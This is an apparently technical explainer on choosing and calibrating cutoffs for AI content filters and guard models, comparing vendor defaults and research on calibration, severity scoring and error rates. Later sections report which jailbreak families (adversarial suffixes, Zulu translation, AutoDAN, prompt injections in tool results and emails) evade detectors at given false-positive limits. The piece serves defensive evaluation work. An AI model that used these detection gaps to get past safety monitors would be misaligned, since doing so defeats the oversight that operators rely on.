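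The wording also leaves unclear whether the filter blocks content at the threshold itself. Microsoft states that its service blocks content that "exceeds" the threshold, so a Medium setting would block only High content. But according to a comment in Microsoft's sample code, the filter blocks both medium and high. Customers can check by sending a few test texts and seeing which the filter blocks.

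Amazon's advice is easier to follow. *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro*, a post republished by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, recommends that customers start at High strength and then measure the false positive rate on sample traffic similar to their own users'.

### Probability and severity

Google's filters give each answer a probability score, which estimates the chance that it belongs to a harm category, and a severity score, which estimates how harmful it might be. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use Gemini outside Google Cloud, illustrates the difference with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but a reader might consider the second more severe.

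The scores a filter uses depend on how the customer reaches the model. In the service that Google describes there, the filter uses only probability. In Google Cloud, the default method uses both scores and blocks an answer if either reaches the chosen level. But Google Cloud's web console, where customers can set the same levels, uses only probability. The same level can therefore block an answer in one place and let it through in another. One of Google Cloud's sample outputs includes a hate speech rating with negligible probability (0.11) and low severity (0.28). At the strictest level, the default method would block an answer on that rating alone, but the console setting would not.

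The default method has also changed between models. According to an earlier version of Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, models older than Gemini 1.5 used only probability by default. A customer who moved to a newer model could keep the same level and get a different blocking rule.

Amazon makes a similar distinction between its two kinds of filter. The older filters report confidence, meaning how likely a text is to be harmful. AWS's *Score definitions* describes the newer score as a measure of how strongly a text matches the definition of a harm, not how certain the classifier is. A customer therefore can't assume that "high confidence" on the old scale corresponds to 0.8 on the new one, or use the new score as the probability p in the cost rule.

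The newer score takes only six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A cutoff of 0.5 therefore blocks the same texts as a cutoff of 0.6. With so few values, it is hard to set a precise false positive rate. Suppose 2% of a customer's harmless texts score 0.6 or more, and 0.3% score 0.8 or more. A customer who wants a rate of 1% has to either accept 2% with a cutoff of 0.6 or raise the cutoff to 0.8 and miss more harmful texts.

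AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* tells customers to choose their own threshold, and to make it low if they want to block more, but doesn't recommend a number. The newer checks never block anything themselves. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that the customer's software decides whether to block a text, try again or send it to a human reviewer.

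### What sample outputs reveal about the cutoffs

OpenAI and Google don't state the scores at which a flag or label changes, but their sample outputs give some clues. OpenAI shows the full result for a frame from a war film, which the service flags for violence at a score of 0.86 but not for graphic violence at 0.38. The cutoff for violence is therefore no higher than 0.86, and the one for graphic violence is above 0.38. Both cutoffs could be 0.5, or they could differ widely.

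Google Cloud's samples narrow one cutoff down much further:

| Scale | Sample scores and their labels |
|---|---|
| Probability | 0.229 negligible; 0.716 medium; 0.954 high |
| Severity | 0.190 negligible; 0.285 low; 0.308 medium; 0.434 medium |

If these samples come from the same version of the filter, medium severity starts somewhere between 0.285 and 0.308, and 0.3 would be a natural choice. The four labels therefore don't divide the scale equally. Google says it rounds the scores to one decimal place, although most of the samples have many more. With rounding, 0.285 and 0.308 would both appear as 0.3, and a customer would see two different labels for the same score.

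The filter gave one answer a harassment probability of 0.716 and blocked it. The user had asked for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe, and the developer had told the model to be as mean as possible. The filter was at its strictest level, but "block medium and above" would have blocked the answer too. Another sample answer to the same prompt had a harassment probability of only 0.0003. These filters score what the model writes, so a user can send the same prompt twice and have only one answer blocked.

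Microsoft defines its levels in words and gives an example text for most of them, so a customer can work out what a setting allows. At the default of Medium, violent scenes in fiction pass if they don't glorify violence. If the customer raises the violence threshold to High, the filter also passes instructions for a violent act against a person, because Microsoft classes these as medium. A lawyer or a teacher could read the definitions and object to that setting.

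The service returns only the label, so a customer can't place a cutoff between medium and high or see whether a text was close to the boundary.

### Whether the filter is on

Google and Google Cloud both say that the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google leaves them off because it considers the models safe enough for most uses without them. Filters that customers can't adjust, such as those against child sexual abuse material, stay on.

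Google Cloud labels "block medium and above" as the default in its instructions for sending requests directly over the web. This label is probably left over from older models. A customer who relied on it could believe a filter was running when it wasn't, so setting the level explicitly is safer.

Leaving the filter off also makes it harder to choose a cutoff later, because Google Cloud then returns no scores and the customer can't see what a given level would have blocked. A separate setting, "block none", returns the scores without blocking anything, but Google doesn't offer it to all customers.

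Microsoft turns its filters on by default and sets the threshold at Medium for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, in both prompts and answers. Customers can't edit the default guardrail, but they can create their own with different thresholds. Only customers with Microsoft's approval can remove the checks for these four harms. Jailbreak detection has no levels and returns yes or no.

Amazon's default depends on how the customer creates the guardrail. A developer who creates it in code must set one filter strength for prompts and another for answers, since AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* lists both as required. The web console fills them in, using Medium for the five harm categories and High for prompt attacks, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings* by Turbot, a company whose software checks and corrects cloud settings.

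OpenAI's service returns flags and scores without blocking anything, so the developer has to write the blocking rule. Some categories, including sexual content involving minors, cover only text, and OpenAI gives an image without text a score of 0 in them. A rule that passes everything below 0.5 would pass every such image without checking it for that harm. The service can also return an error instead of scores, and the developer has to decide whether the text passes in that case.

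### The error figures that providers publish

In OpenAI's June 2026 document for developers, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. One common way to calculate AUPRC is to sort the texts by score, work out the precision at each harmful text, and take the average.

Of the six texts in the earlier AUROC example, the two with the highest scores are harmful, the third is harmless, and the fourth is the last harmful one. Precision at the three harmful texts is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which gives an AUPRC of 0.92. If the test set contained ten copies of each harmless text, ten harmless texts would rank above the last harmful one, precision at that point would fall to 3/13, and AUPRC would fall to 0.74. AUROC would stay at 0.89, because each harmful text would still score higher than the same share of harmless texts.

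AUPRC depends on how common a harm is in the test set, which OpenAI doesn't report here. Every subcategory has a lower AUPRC than its parent category. Threatening hate, for example, has 0.711, compared with 0.790 for hate as a whole. The classifier may be worse at recognising the narrower harms, but their rarity alone could also produce this pattern. The tests date from the model's release in September 2024, and OpenAI notes that they don't cover newer datasets.

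Performance also varies by language. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the new model improved by a factor of 6.4 in Telugu. If this refers to AUPRC, the metric in the accompanying chart, the old model scored at most about 0.16 in Telugu, since the maximum is 1. Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters in eight languages and warns that false positive rates may differ in others.

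Amazon comes closest to publishing an error rate. A 2025 company post, available as HKU SPACE's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), covers a newer version of the filters, the Standard tier. It has a detection rate of over 78% and a balanced accuracy of over 88% in the 14 most common languages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless texts that pass:

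balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

If the two figures were exactly 78% and 88%, the false positive rate would be 2%. The service with a million exchanges a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, would then get about 20,000 false flags and 780 correct ones each day, a precision of about 4%. Because Amazon gives both figures only as minimums, the real false positive rate could be lower or higher. It also changes with the filter strength, so a customer needs to know which strength Amazon tested.

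The same formula helps interpret Amazon's comparison with its older Classic tier. For prompt attacks, the detection rate rose by 30% and balanced accuracy by 16%. If these are percentage points, better detection accounts for 15 of the 16 points, and a drop of about 2 points in the false positive rate accounts for the remaining one.

A more prominent Amazon figure is less useful because AWS describes it in two different ways. Its product page says its guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, which would be a best-case detection rate. But in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*, AWS calls the same 88% "accuracy", a measure that normally also counts harmless texts and is of little use when harm is rare.

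### When the provider changes the classifier

A customer's cutoff can stay the same while the provider replaces the classifier that produces the scores. In 2024, OpenAI announced that its scores now matched the probability of a violation more closely and would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". OpenAI says in its current guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies based on the scores may need recalibration.

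These two statements can both be true, since "more consistent" still allows some change. But a developer who chose a cutoff of 0.7 because of the first statement can't count on keeping the same error rates. OpenAI's June 2026 document still describes the September 2024 model, so the warning seems mainly about future upgrades.

OpenAI says the scores are calibrated, but in the announcement it doesn't give a calibration error or describe the traffic on which it checked them. Scores that are calibrated on OpenAI's traffic may not be calibrated on a children's learning site or a crime writers' forum, where the base rates differ.

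Google Cloud ties its filter to the model version and doesn't update it for released models, although a new model may come with a new filter. Amazon updates the classifiers behind Bedrock Guardrails automatically, so customers can get new error rates without changing anything themselves. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* recommends that customers keep testing.

### How a paper's cutoff becomes a default

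Some defaults come from research papers. *HarmAug* (2024) presents HarmAug-Guard, a 435-million-parameter guard model that learned from a much larger one and has an AUPRC and F1 comparable to those of models with more than 7 billion parameters. Mozilla.ai, a company that makes open-source AI tools, includes HarmAug-Guard in any-guardrail, a library that gives developers a common interface to many guardrails. Mozilla.ai sets the model's default threshold at 0.5 and says in the documentation that this value comes from the paper.

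Mozilla.ai also publishes test results for the model at its default setting:

| Test | Kind of text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NotInject | Harmless prompts with words typical of prompt injections | 1.8% false positives |
| XSTest | Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | 3.6% false positives |
| OR-Bench | Harmless prompts that models tend to refuse | 28.8% false positives |
| Gandalf | Attempts to trick a chatbot into revealing a password | 31.3% detected |

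The false positive rate at the same cutoff is 16 times as high on OR-Bench as on NotInject. The harmless prompts in these tests are difficult by design, so the rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower than 28.8%. Still, the results show that a reader can learn little about errors from the 0.5 cutoff alone. A shared cutoff can be convenient for comparing models in a paper, but a company that adopts it has not yet considered how many false alarms its users will accept.

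The library also adds its own cutoff to OpenAI's moderation service. According to the documentation for *OpenAI Moderation*, the library rejects a text if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score is above 0.5. If OpenAI's own cutoff for a category were 0.7, a text with a score of 0.6 would pass OpenAI's check but fail the library's. Raising the library's cutoff to 0.9 would remove only rejections that the library had added, because it would still reject everything OpenAI flags. Mozilla.ai has not yet recorded any benchmark results for this combined rule.

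## Checking what the score measures

An operator can interpret Mozilla.ai's default threshold of 0.5 only if they know what the score measures. A score of 0.7 could mean that a text has a 70% chance of breaking a policy, that 70% of people would object to it, that it is fairly harmful, or only that it ranks above most other texts. An operator can test each reading, but each requires different evidence.

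| What 0.7 could mean | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| A 70% chance of breaking the policy | Reviewers label a sample of live traffic, and about 70% of the texts scored near 0.7 break the policy |
| 70% of raters would object | Many people rate each text, and about 70% of them object to texts scored near 0.7 |
| Fairly serious harm | Reviewers grade texts on a written severity scale, and texts scored near 0.7 land in the matching grade |
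| A place in a ranking | Harmful texts usually score higher than harmless ones |

To test the first reading, an operator needs labelled texts with scores near the one being tested. For a score of 0.7, the operator needs about 320 texts scored close to that value to estimate the harmful share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

Perspective API, a free service that scores online comments for toxicity, uses the second reading. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes the scores as based on the impact people perceive a text to have on a conversation. According to its documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. This reading suits toxicity because people rarely agree about it. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021),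 raters disagreed to some extent on 85% of comments.

A score can exactly match the share of raters who object to a text and still be wrong as the probability that the text is labeled objectionable. Suppose each rater independently has a 70% chance of objecting. A majority will object 78% of the time with three raters and 92% of the time with eleven. If the dataset sets its labels by majority vote, a score of 0.7 is too low as the probability of that label.

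A likely violation can also be less severe than an unlikely one. A crude insult may be certain to break a rule but do little harm, while an ambiguous chemistry question may have only a 2% chance of being part of a weapons project. An operator who mistakes probability for severity would treat the insult as the greater danger. In the cost rule, severity affects C_FN, the cost of a miss. If missing the insult is as bad as one false block, the cutoff for insults is 0.5. If missing the weapons project is 999 times as bad as a false block, the cutoff for such questions is 0.001, so a 2% chance is enough to block the question.

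### The 2024 test of guard models as probabilities

Liu and colleagues tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets in 2024. The models included three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. All nine could judge answers, and six could also judge prompts. The researchers calculated each model's expected calibration error using 15 bins.

Average calibration error on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5%, and on answers from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0%. Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. On one test set, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard made most of their predictions with a confidence above 90%, but they were right less often than that.

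The error also varied with the text. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. The original Llama Guard's was 10.5% on answers written by the language model Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers written by another model, Solar. These last two figures are rough because they come from only 69 and 45 answers, and chance alone produces a sizeable error when so few texts are spread over 15 bins.

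On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of its verdicts can be wrong, so overconfidence can account for no more than about 13 points of the calibration error. If both figures describe the same verdicts, the rest must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. In that case, an operator who raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 to reduce false alarms could miss many of the attacks that WildGuard had caught. The test used only attacks, so it doesn't show how well the scores are calibrated on ordinary traffic.

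Liu and colleagues also replaced answers with a blank space to test what affected the score. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank answers an average 63% probability of being safe after a harmless prompt, but only 16% after a harmful one. Its score for an answer therefore depends partly on the prompt.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, found the same problem with real answers. They paired each of 250 harmless answers with a harmless prompt and then with a harmful one. The share of answers flagged by Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was 42 percentage points higher with the harmful prompts. For NemoGuard, which has separate instructions for judging prompts and answers, the increase was 0.4 points. The effect matters to an operator who wants to block harmful answers but let refusals through, because a refusal is a harmless answer to a harmful prompt.

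### Correcting the probabilities

Temperature scaling divides both logits by the same number, T, before turning them into a probability:

p = exp(z_unsafe / T) / (exp(z_unsafe / T) + exp(z_safe / T))

The logits 3 and 1 from the earlier example give p = 0.88. Dividing them by T = 2 gives 1.5 and 0.5, and p falls to 0.73. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence, and a T below 1 moves scores away from 0.5. Developers choose the T that makes the correct labels most probable on a labelled sample.

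Like squaring the scores, temperature scaling leaves their order unchanged, so it can't help a guardrail catch more attacks at the same false positive rate. Verdicts at a cutoff of 0.5 also stay the same. At a cutoff of 0.8, however, the guardrail would block the example text before scaling and let it through afterwards, so an operator who scales the scores has to choose the cutoff again.

Liu and colleagues tried two other corrections that need no labels. Contextual calibration measures which verdict the guard model prefers for a blank input, then divides that preference out of every score. Batch calibration does the same with the average score of a batch of real texts. These are the average calibration errors, calculated from the results for each model:

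| Correction | Prompts, 6 models | Answers, 9 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 21.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5% | 26.4% |
| Batch calibration | 25.7% | 21.4% |

None of the corrections comes close to solving the problem. Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts, where it helped five of the six models, but it raised WildGuard's average error from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, which raises a score of 0.01 to 0.67. This reduced the error from 4.4% to 0.2% on a test set in which every prompt was harmful, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on a mixed set from OpenAI.

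Batch calibration has a similar weakness because it moves a text with an average score to 0.5. If the average score on live traffic is 0.01, calibration will turn many ordinary texts into borderline cases.

Temperature scaling worked better when T was fitted on labelled examples from the same source as the test data. Liu and colleagues first fitted T on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless ones with dangerous-sounding words, and used that value for every test. On WildGuard's test prompts, it reduced the original Llama Guard's error only from 28.6% to 26.0%. Fitting T on 100 examples from WildGuard's own training data reduced the error to 19.9%. When Llama Guard 3 classified answers, the XSTest value raised the error from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the value from the 100 examples lowered it to 8.6%. A small labelled sample of an operator's own traffic is therefore likely to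 be more useful than a larger public dataset.

### What later work found

Some newer guard models have much better calibrated scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, which reads text and images and has a calibration error of 4.3%. Scaling the scores with a single temperature reduces this to 1.5%. Other improvements have been smaller. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training meant to make scores depend more on a text's meaning than on its wording. This training cut the calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but the larger of the two Llama Guard 3 models still had an error of about 23%.

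*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to correct a small guard model's calibration on unfamiliar kinds of input, such as logs of an AI agent's actions. Without correction, the average calibration error was 30.0%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 18.5% and contextual calibration to 15.3%. Thermometer, which trains a separate model to predict a suitable temperature, reduced it to 10.3%.

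The lowest error, 7.9%, came from building calibration into the training. The researchers wrote each training case in several forms, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. They penalised the guard model when its confidence on one form was higher than the average probability it gave the correct label on the other forms. F1 differed by less than half a point among the four methods, so comparing F1 alone would not have revealed the improvement.

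Another approach is to train a second model to predict whether a guardrail's verdict is right. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), the best combination of predictor and guardrail still had an average calibration error of 20.6% on datasets held out from training.

A model can rank texts well without giving good probabilities. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, which estimates whether a text is more likely as an example of safe or of unsafe writing. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model had a higher area under the precision-recall curve than LLaDA-Guard (89.8% against 84.5%), but a lower F1 at a cutoff of 0.5 (68.9% against 77.6%). An operator who kept the cutoff at 0.5 would do better with LLaDA-Guard, but one who could measure errors and move the cutoff might prefer Qwen3Guard.

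Some scores leave almost no room to move a cutoff. Na examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. When false positives were limited to 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. F1 would not have shown this problem, because the model's F1 on harmful answers was within a point of ResponseGuard's.

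### FlexBench and changing standards

A platform may prefer a severity score because its rules can become stricter or looser. X, for example, allows consensual adult content with a label, while some Reddit communities restrict it. Ding and colleagues built a test called FlexBench to measure how guard models handle such differences. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-answer pairs, covering seven categories of harm.

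Each text belongs to one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Half the texts are benign, and the rest are split equally among the other four tiers. The strict standard counts every tier except benign as unsafe, and the loose standard counts only high and extreme.

The researchers refitted the cutoff of each open guard model for each standard, using separate validation texts. GPT-5 received written instructions for each standard instead. These are the F1 results for prompts, with refitted cutoffs for FlexGuard:

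| Standard | Unsafe share | F1 if everything is flagged | Qwen3Guard | GPT-5 | FlexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 66.7% | 83.0% | 71.0% | 84.0% |
| Moderate | 37.5% | 54.5% | 75.2% | 77.6% | 83.1% |
| Loose | 25% | 40.0% | 67.1% | 71.3% | 78.3% |

Qwen3Guard's F1 was 19.2% lower, in relative terms, under the loose standard than under the strict one. GPT-5's worst result was over 8% below its best. Ding and colleagues conclude that refitting a cutoff or rewriting the instructions does not make these models reliable when the standard changes.

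Qwen3Guard's score drops partly because F1 tends to fall as harmful texts become rarer. If a classifier caught 85% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones under every standard, its F1 would still fall from 82.9% under the strict standard to 69.4% under the loose one. That would account for most of the 19.2% drop.

The refitting also failed in some cases. For answers under the moderate standard, WildGuard's F1 fell from 77.5% with its default verdicts to 54.55% with the refitted cutoff, the same as flagging every answer. An operator who refits a cutoff should compare it with the old one on fresh texts before using it.

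Qwen3Guard's results on answers are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. Its F1 was 69.2% under the strict standard, barely better than flagging every answer, and 81.2% under the moderate standard, even though fewer answers counted as unsafe under that one. This is probably because its scores don't separate mildly harmful answers from benign ones. No cutoff can fix that, because a cutoff can only divide texts with different scores.

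### How FlexGuard learns severity

Most public training data has only safe and unsafe labels, so Ding and colleagues used an AI model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, to add severity scores from 0 to 100. For prompts, the scoring instructions start from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, depending on the tier, and add or subtract a few points for details such as clear intent or vague wording. The researchers then adjusted each score to fit the original label:

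- for texts labelled safe, score = 0.4 × original score
- for texts labelled unsafe, score = 30 + 0.7 × original score

An original score of 90 becomes 36 if the label is "safe" and 93 if it is "unsafe". Ding and colleagues call this adjustment calibration, but it doesn't make the score a probability. Because of the adjustment, FlexGuard learns a mixture of severity and the old labels. A text labelled unsafe can't have a training score below 30, so the strict cutoff of 20 would block it however mild it is.

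FlexGuard was first trained to write a short analysis followed by a category and a score. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, then improved its accuracy. The reward was 1 point for the right category or −1 for a wrong one, plus between −2 and 2 points depending on how close the score was to the target.

With the fixed cutoffs of 20, 40 and 60, FlexGuard had an average F1 of 80.3% on prompts and 78.7% on answers. Refitting the cutoffs raised these figures to 81.8% and 80.3%. The best competing models were Doubao-1.8 on prompts, with 77.3%, and GPT-5 on answers, with 77.4%. The fixed cutoffs therefore work quite well for operators without labelled data, if their idea of "moderate" matches the one in the instructions.

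The severity scores made a large difference. A version trained only on safe and unsafe labels averaged about 64% on both prompts and answers. However, FlexGuard was trained with the same severity rules that define the correct labels in FlexBench, an advantage the other guard models lacked. Its F1 also varied with the standard, even with refitted cutoffs. Its worst F1 was about 7% below its best on prompts and 8% below on answers.

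In Ding and colleagues' comparison, FlexGuard scored about the same as other guard models on public datasets with ordinary safe and unsafe labels. On prompts, it averaged 84.0%, against 84.4% for BingoGuard (2025), an earlier model that rates severity from 0 to 4. On answers, FlexGuard led with 88.3%, against 87.6% for the best version of Qwen3Guard.

### What a cutoff means when people disagree

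The labels behind these scores are uncertain too. For FlexBench, an AI annotator suggested a category and a severity tier for each text, and people checked the suggestions. The paper reports that the AI and human annotators agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of answers. But it gives the same two figures for Doubao-1.6-Pro in a separate check, in which people labelled 1,000 training texts from scratch, so it is unclear which comparison the figures describe. People checking a suggestion may be inclined to accept it, which would raise the agreement rate. In the separate check, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the human annotators on 51% to 56% of texts.

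FlexGuard's two sources of training data have similar problems. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), human annotators agreed about 74% of the time, and a majority vote settled the label for each conversation. Annotators for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) relabelled prompts from the other source, WildGuardMix, and changed 27.5% of the safe or unsafe labels. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of AI annotators also gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of texts from a widely used safety dataset.

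Wrong labels matter most when the limit on false positives is strict, because harmful texts mislabelled as harmless push the cutoff up. If 1% of the supposedly harmless sample is mislabelled and the guardrail catches 90% of harmful texts, the mislabelled texts alone add 0.9 percentage points to the measured false positive rate, which is nine times a limit of 0.1%.

One reply is that a threshold needs only a useful ranking and a measured error rate, as when it is set to meet a false positive budget. Raters don't have to agree on exact severity for a ranking to be useful. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, four annotators had median harm ratings ranging from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically (correlation 0.99). This result covers only whole categories, though, while a guardrail has to rank individual texts.

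Both *Paved with True Intents* and *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), in which people rated AI answers for harm, found that people who disagree about an individual text mostly choose neighbouring grades. A cutoff that separates benign texts from extreme ones can therefore be reliable even if the annotators often disagree. A cutoff between two neighbouring tiers is much less certain, and FlexGuard's cutoffs for the strict, moderate and loose standards all lie between neighbouring tiers. Choosing 42 instead of 40 may measurably change the flag rate, but the labels are too uncertain to show that 42 is a better definition of harm.

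The reply also depends on an error rate, and measuring that rate requires labels. Annotators in *DisaBench* disagreed about 143 of 525 AI answers, and a fifth person decided those cases. In the end, 23.6% of the answers were labelled harmful. That share would have been 12.8% if every disputed answer had counted as harmless, and 40% if every one had counted as harmful.

Better instructions can remove some of this disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that human annotators sometimes chose one category for a conversation when several applied. For the remaining disagreement, an operator can calculate the error rates twice, counting the disputed texts first as harmful and then as harmless. If the guardrail's false positive rate is within the operator's limit both times, the dispute doesn't affect whether the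 cutoff meets that limit. If the rate is within the limit only once, the operator has to decide what the policy says about the disputed texts before choosing a cutoff.

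## Testing the cutoff on new kinds of text

With careful labels, an operator can measure a guardrail's error rates on one set of texts. In use, the guardrail also processes customers' messages in other languages, questions about this week's news, and styles of attack that did not exist when the operator chose the cutoff. The operator has to test the cutoff on new texts of these kinds, not used in setting it, to learn the error rates on them.

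### How to run the test

The operator takes harmless texts from one source, sets the cutoff to meet a chosen false positive budget, and keeps it fixed. Tehabsim and colleagues then use that cutoff to calculate a false positive rate for each new source of harmless text and a detection rate for each type of attack.

The test is informative only if the new sources really differ from the old one. Kramár and colleagues made all their test sets differ from their training and validation data. One set contains harmless coding prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens, and the probes had not been trained on long texts.

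A false positive rate averaged over all sources hides the differences between them and changes with the mix of text. Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 0.4% of ordinary questions and 17.4% of business emails. Its overall false positive rate is 2.1% if a tenth of the harmless traffic is email, and 8.9% if half of it is. An operator who knows both rates can work out the overall rate for any mix.

Traffic can change in three ways, which affect different figures. The table applies them one at a time to the earlier service with a million exchanges a day:

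| Change | False positive rate | Detection rate | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% | 1.09% | 8.3% |
| Harmless texts score higher | 3% | 90% | 3.09% | 2.9% |
| Harmful texts score lower | 1% | 45% | 1.04% | 4.3% |
| Harmful texts become twice as common | 1% | 90% | 1.18% | 15.3% |

In practice these changes often come together, since a new group of users brings its own harmless questions and its own abuse.

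### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested what happens to a cutoff when the harmless text changes. All four detectors they tested use the internals of the model they guard. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect uses activations linked to refusals, and the fourth is a linear probe. The researchers ran the detectors on four small open chat models from 2023 and 2024, with twelve families of published jailbreaks. For comparison, they added a simple check for text that a language model predicts poorly.

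They first set each cutoff for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's rate stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat's real user prompts, it was 2.3 to 5.4 times the budget. They then reset the cutoffs on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and measured the false positive rate on 500 others. These are the results for MTK:

| Guarded model | False positives, Dolly cutoff | False positives, reset cutoff | Average detection, reset cutoff |
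|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% |

The other detectors had the same problem. On WildChat, the Dolly cutoffs exceeded the 5% budget in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and detector, counting the simple check as a detector.

With a sample of only 200 prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 9% by chance, but most of the results were above that. A ToxicChat sample no larger than the Dolly one gave MTK a lower false positive rate on real users' prompts, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. The gap arises because Dolly prompts get lower scores than the prompts real users write. MTK and the linear probe had also used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which made Dolly an especially easy test for them.

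Resetting the cutoff brought the false positive rate back to about 5% but lowered detection, from an average of 96.5% to 57.0% for MTK on Llama-2. An evaluation using only Dolly for harmless prompts would have shown about 5% false positives and 96.5% detection, but MTK could not achieve both at once on ToxicChat with any cutoff.

The averages also hide attack families that MTK almost never caught at the reset cutoff:

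| Attack family | Guarded model | AUROC | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA, which adds a suffix to the request | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| SAA | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| SAA | Mistral | 0.981 | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Translation into Zulu | Llama-3 | 0.975 | 75.2% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | Llama-2 | 0.969 | 93.6% |

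A guardrail can have an AUROC above 0.9 on a family of attacks and still detect almost none of them if their scores are very similar. Suppose all the attacks get the same score, and 8% of harmless prompts score higher. The AUROC is then 0.92. A cutoff that flags 5% of harmless prompts is above the attacks' score and catches none of them, but a cutoff that flags 9% catches them all. Detection of SAA on Llama-2 nearly followed this pattern, rising from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

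The suffix was responsible for most of the missed SAA attacks on the two Llama models. When the researchers added SAA suffixes to 850 different harmful requests, MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3.

The gaps were much wider when the false-positive limit was tightened to 1%. MTK's average detection on Llama-2 was 12.5%, and the best result from any of the four detectors was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3. The simple check still caught every SAA attack on three of the four models, because the suffixes are unusual text, but its average detection across the attack families was at most 17.1%.

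Adding examples of a missed attack can help detect it, but can also weaken detection of other attacks. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts and reset the cutoff. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, SAA detection fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who fixes one gap therefore has to retest all the other families.

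The detection rates measure how many attack prompts were caught, not how much harm the detectors would have prevented. When the researchers read 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three met their stricter standard of actionable harm. The attackers in this study also did not try to evade the detectors.

### Holding out whole datasets

A classifier can also do well on a test because the texts resemble its training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this with 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets. For each dataset, Fomin trained a linear probe on the other 16 and tested it on the one left out. The average AUROC was 0.996 in an ordinary test, where the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. AUROC over all the prompts fell to 0.912 when the probe was tested on datasets left out of its training.

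This may be partly because the probe can learn to recognise the datasets. Eleven of them contain only attacks or only harmless text, so identifying a prompt's source also reveals its label. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

With the cutoff frozen at 0.5, the error rates on unfamiliar datasets varied widely:

| Harmless dataset | Flagged | Attack dataset | Caught |
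|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly instructions | 0.4% | InjecAgent, instructions hidden in tool results | 98.9% |
| OpenOrca instructions | 2.0% | AdvBench, direct harmful requests | 90.8% |
| SoftAge prompts | 4.9% | Mosscap, attempts to extract a password | 79.4% |
| 10k Prompts | 7.6% | LLMail, instructions hidden in emails | 71.4% |
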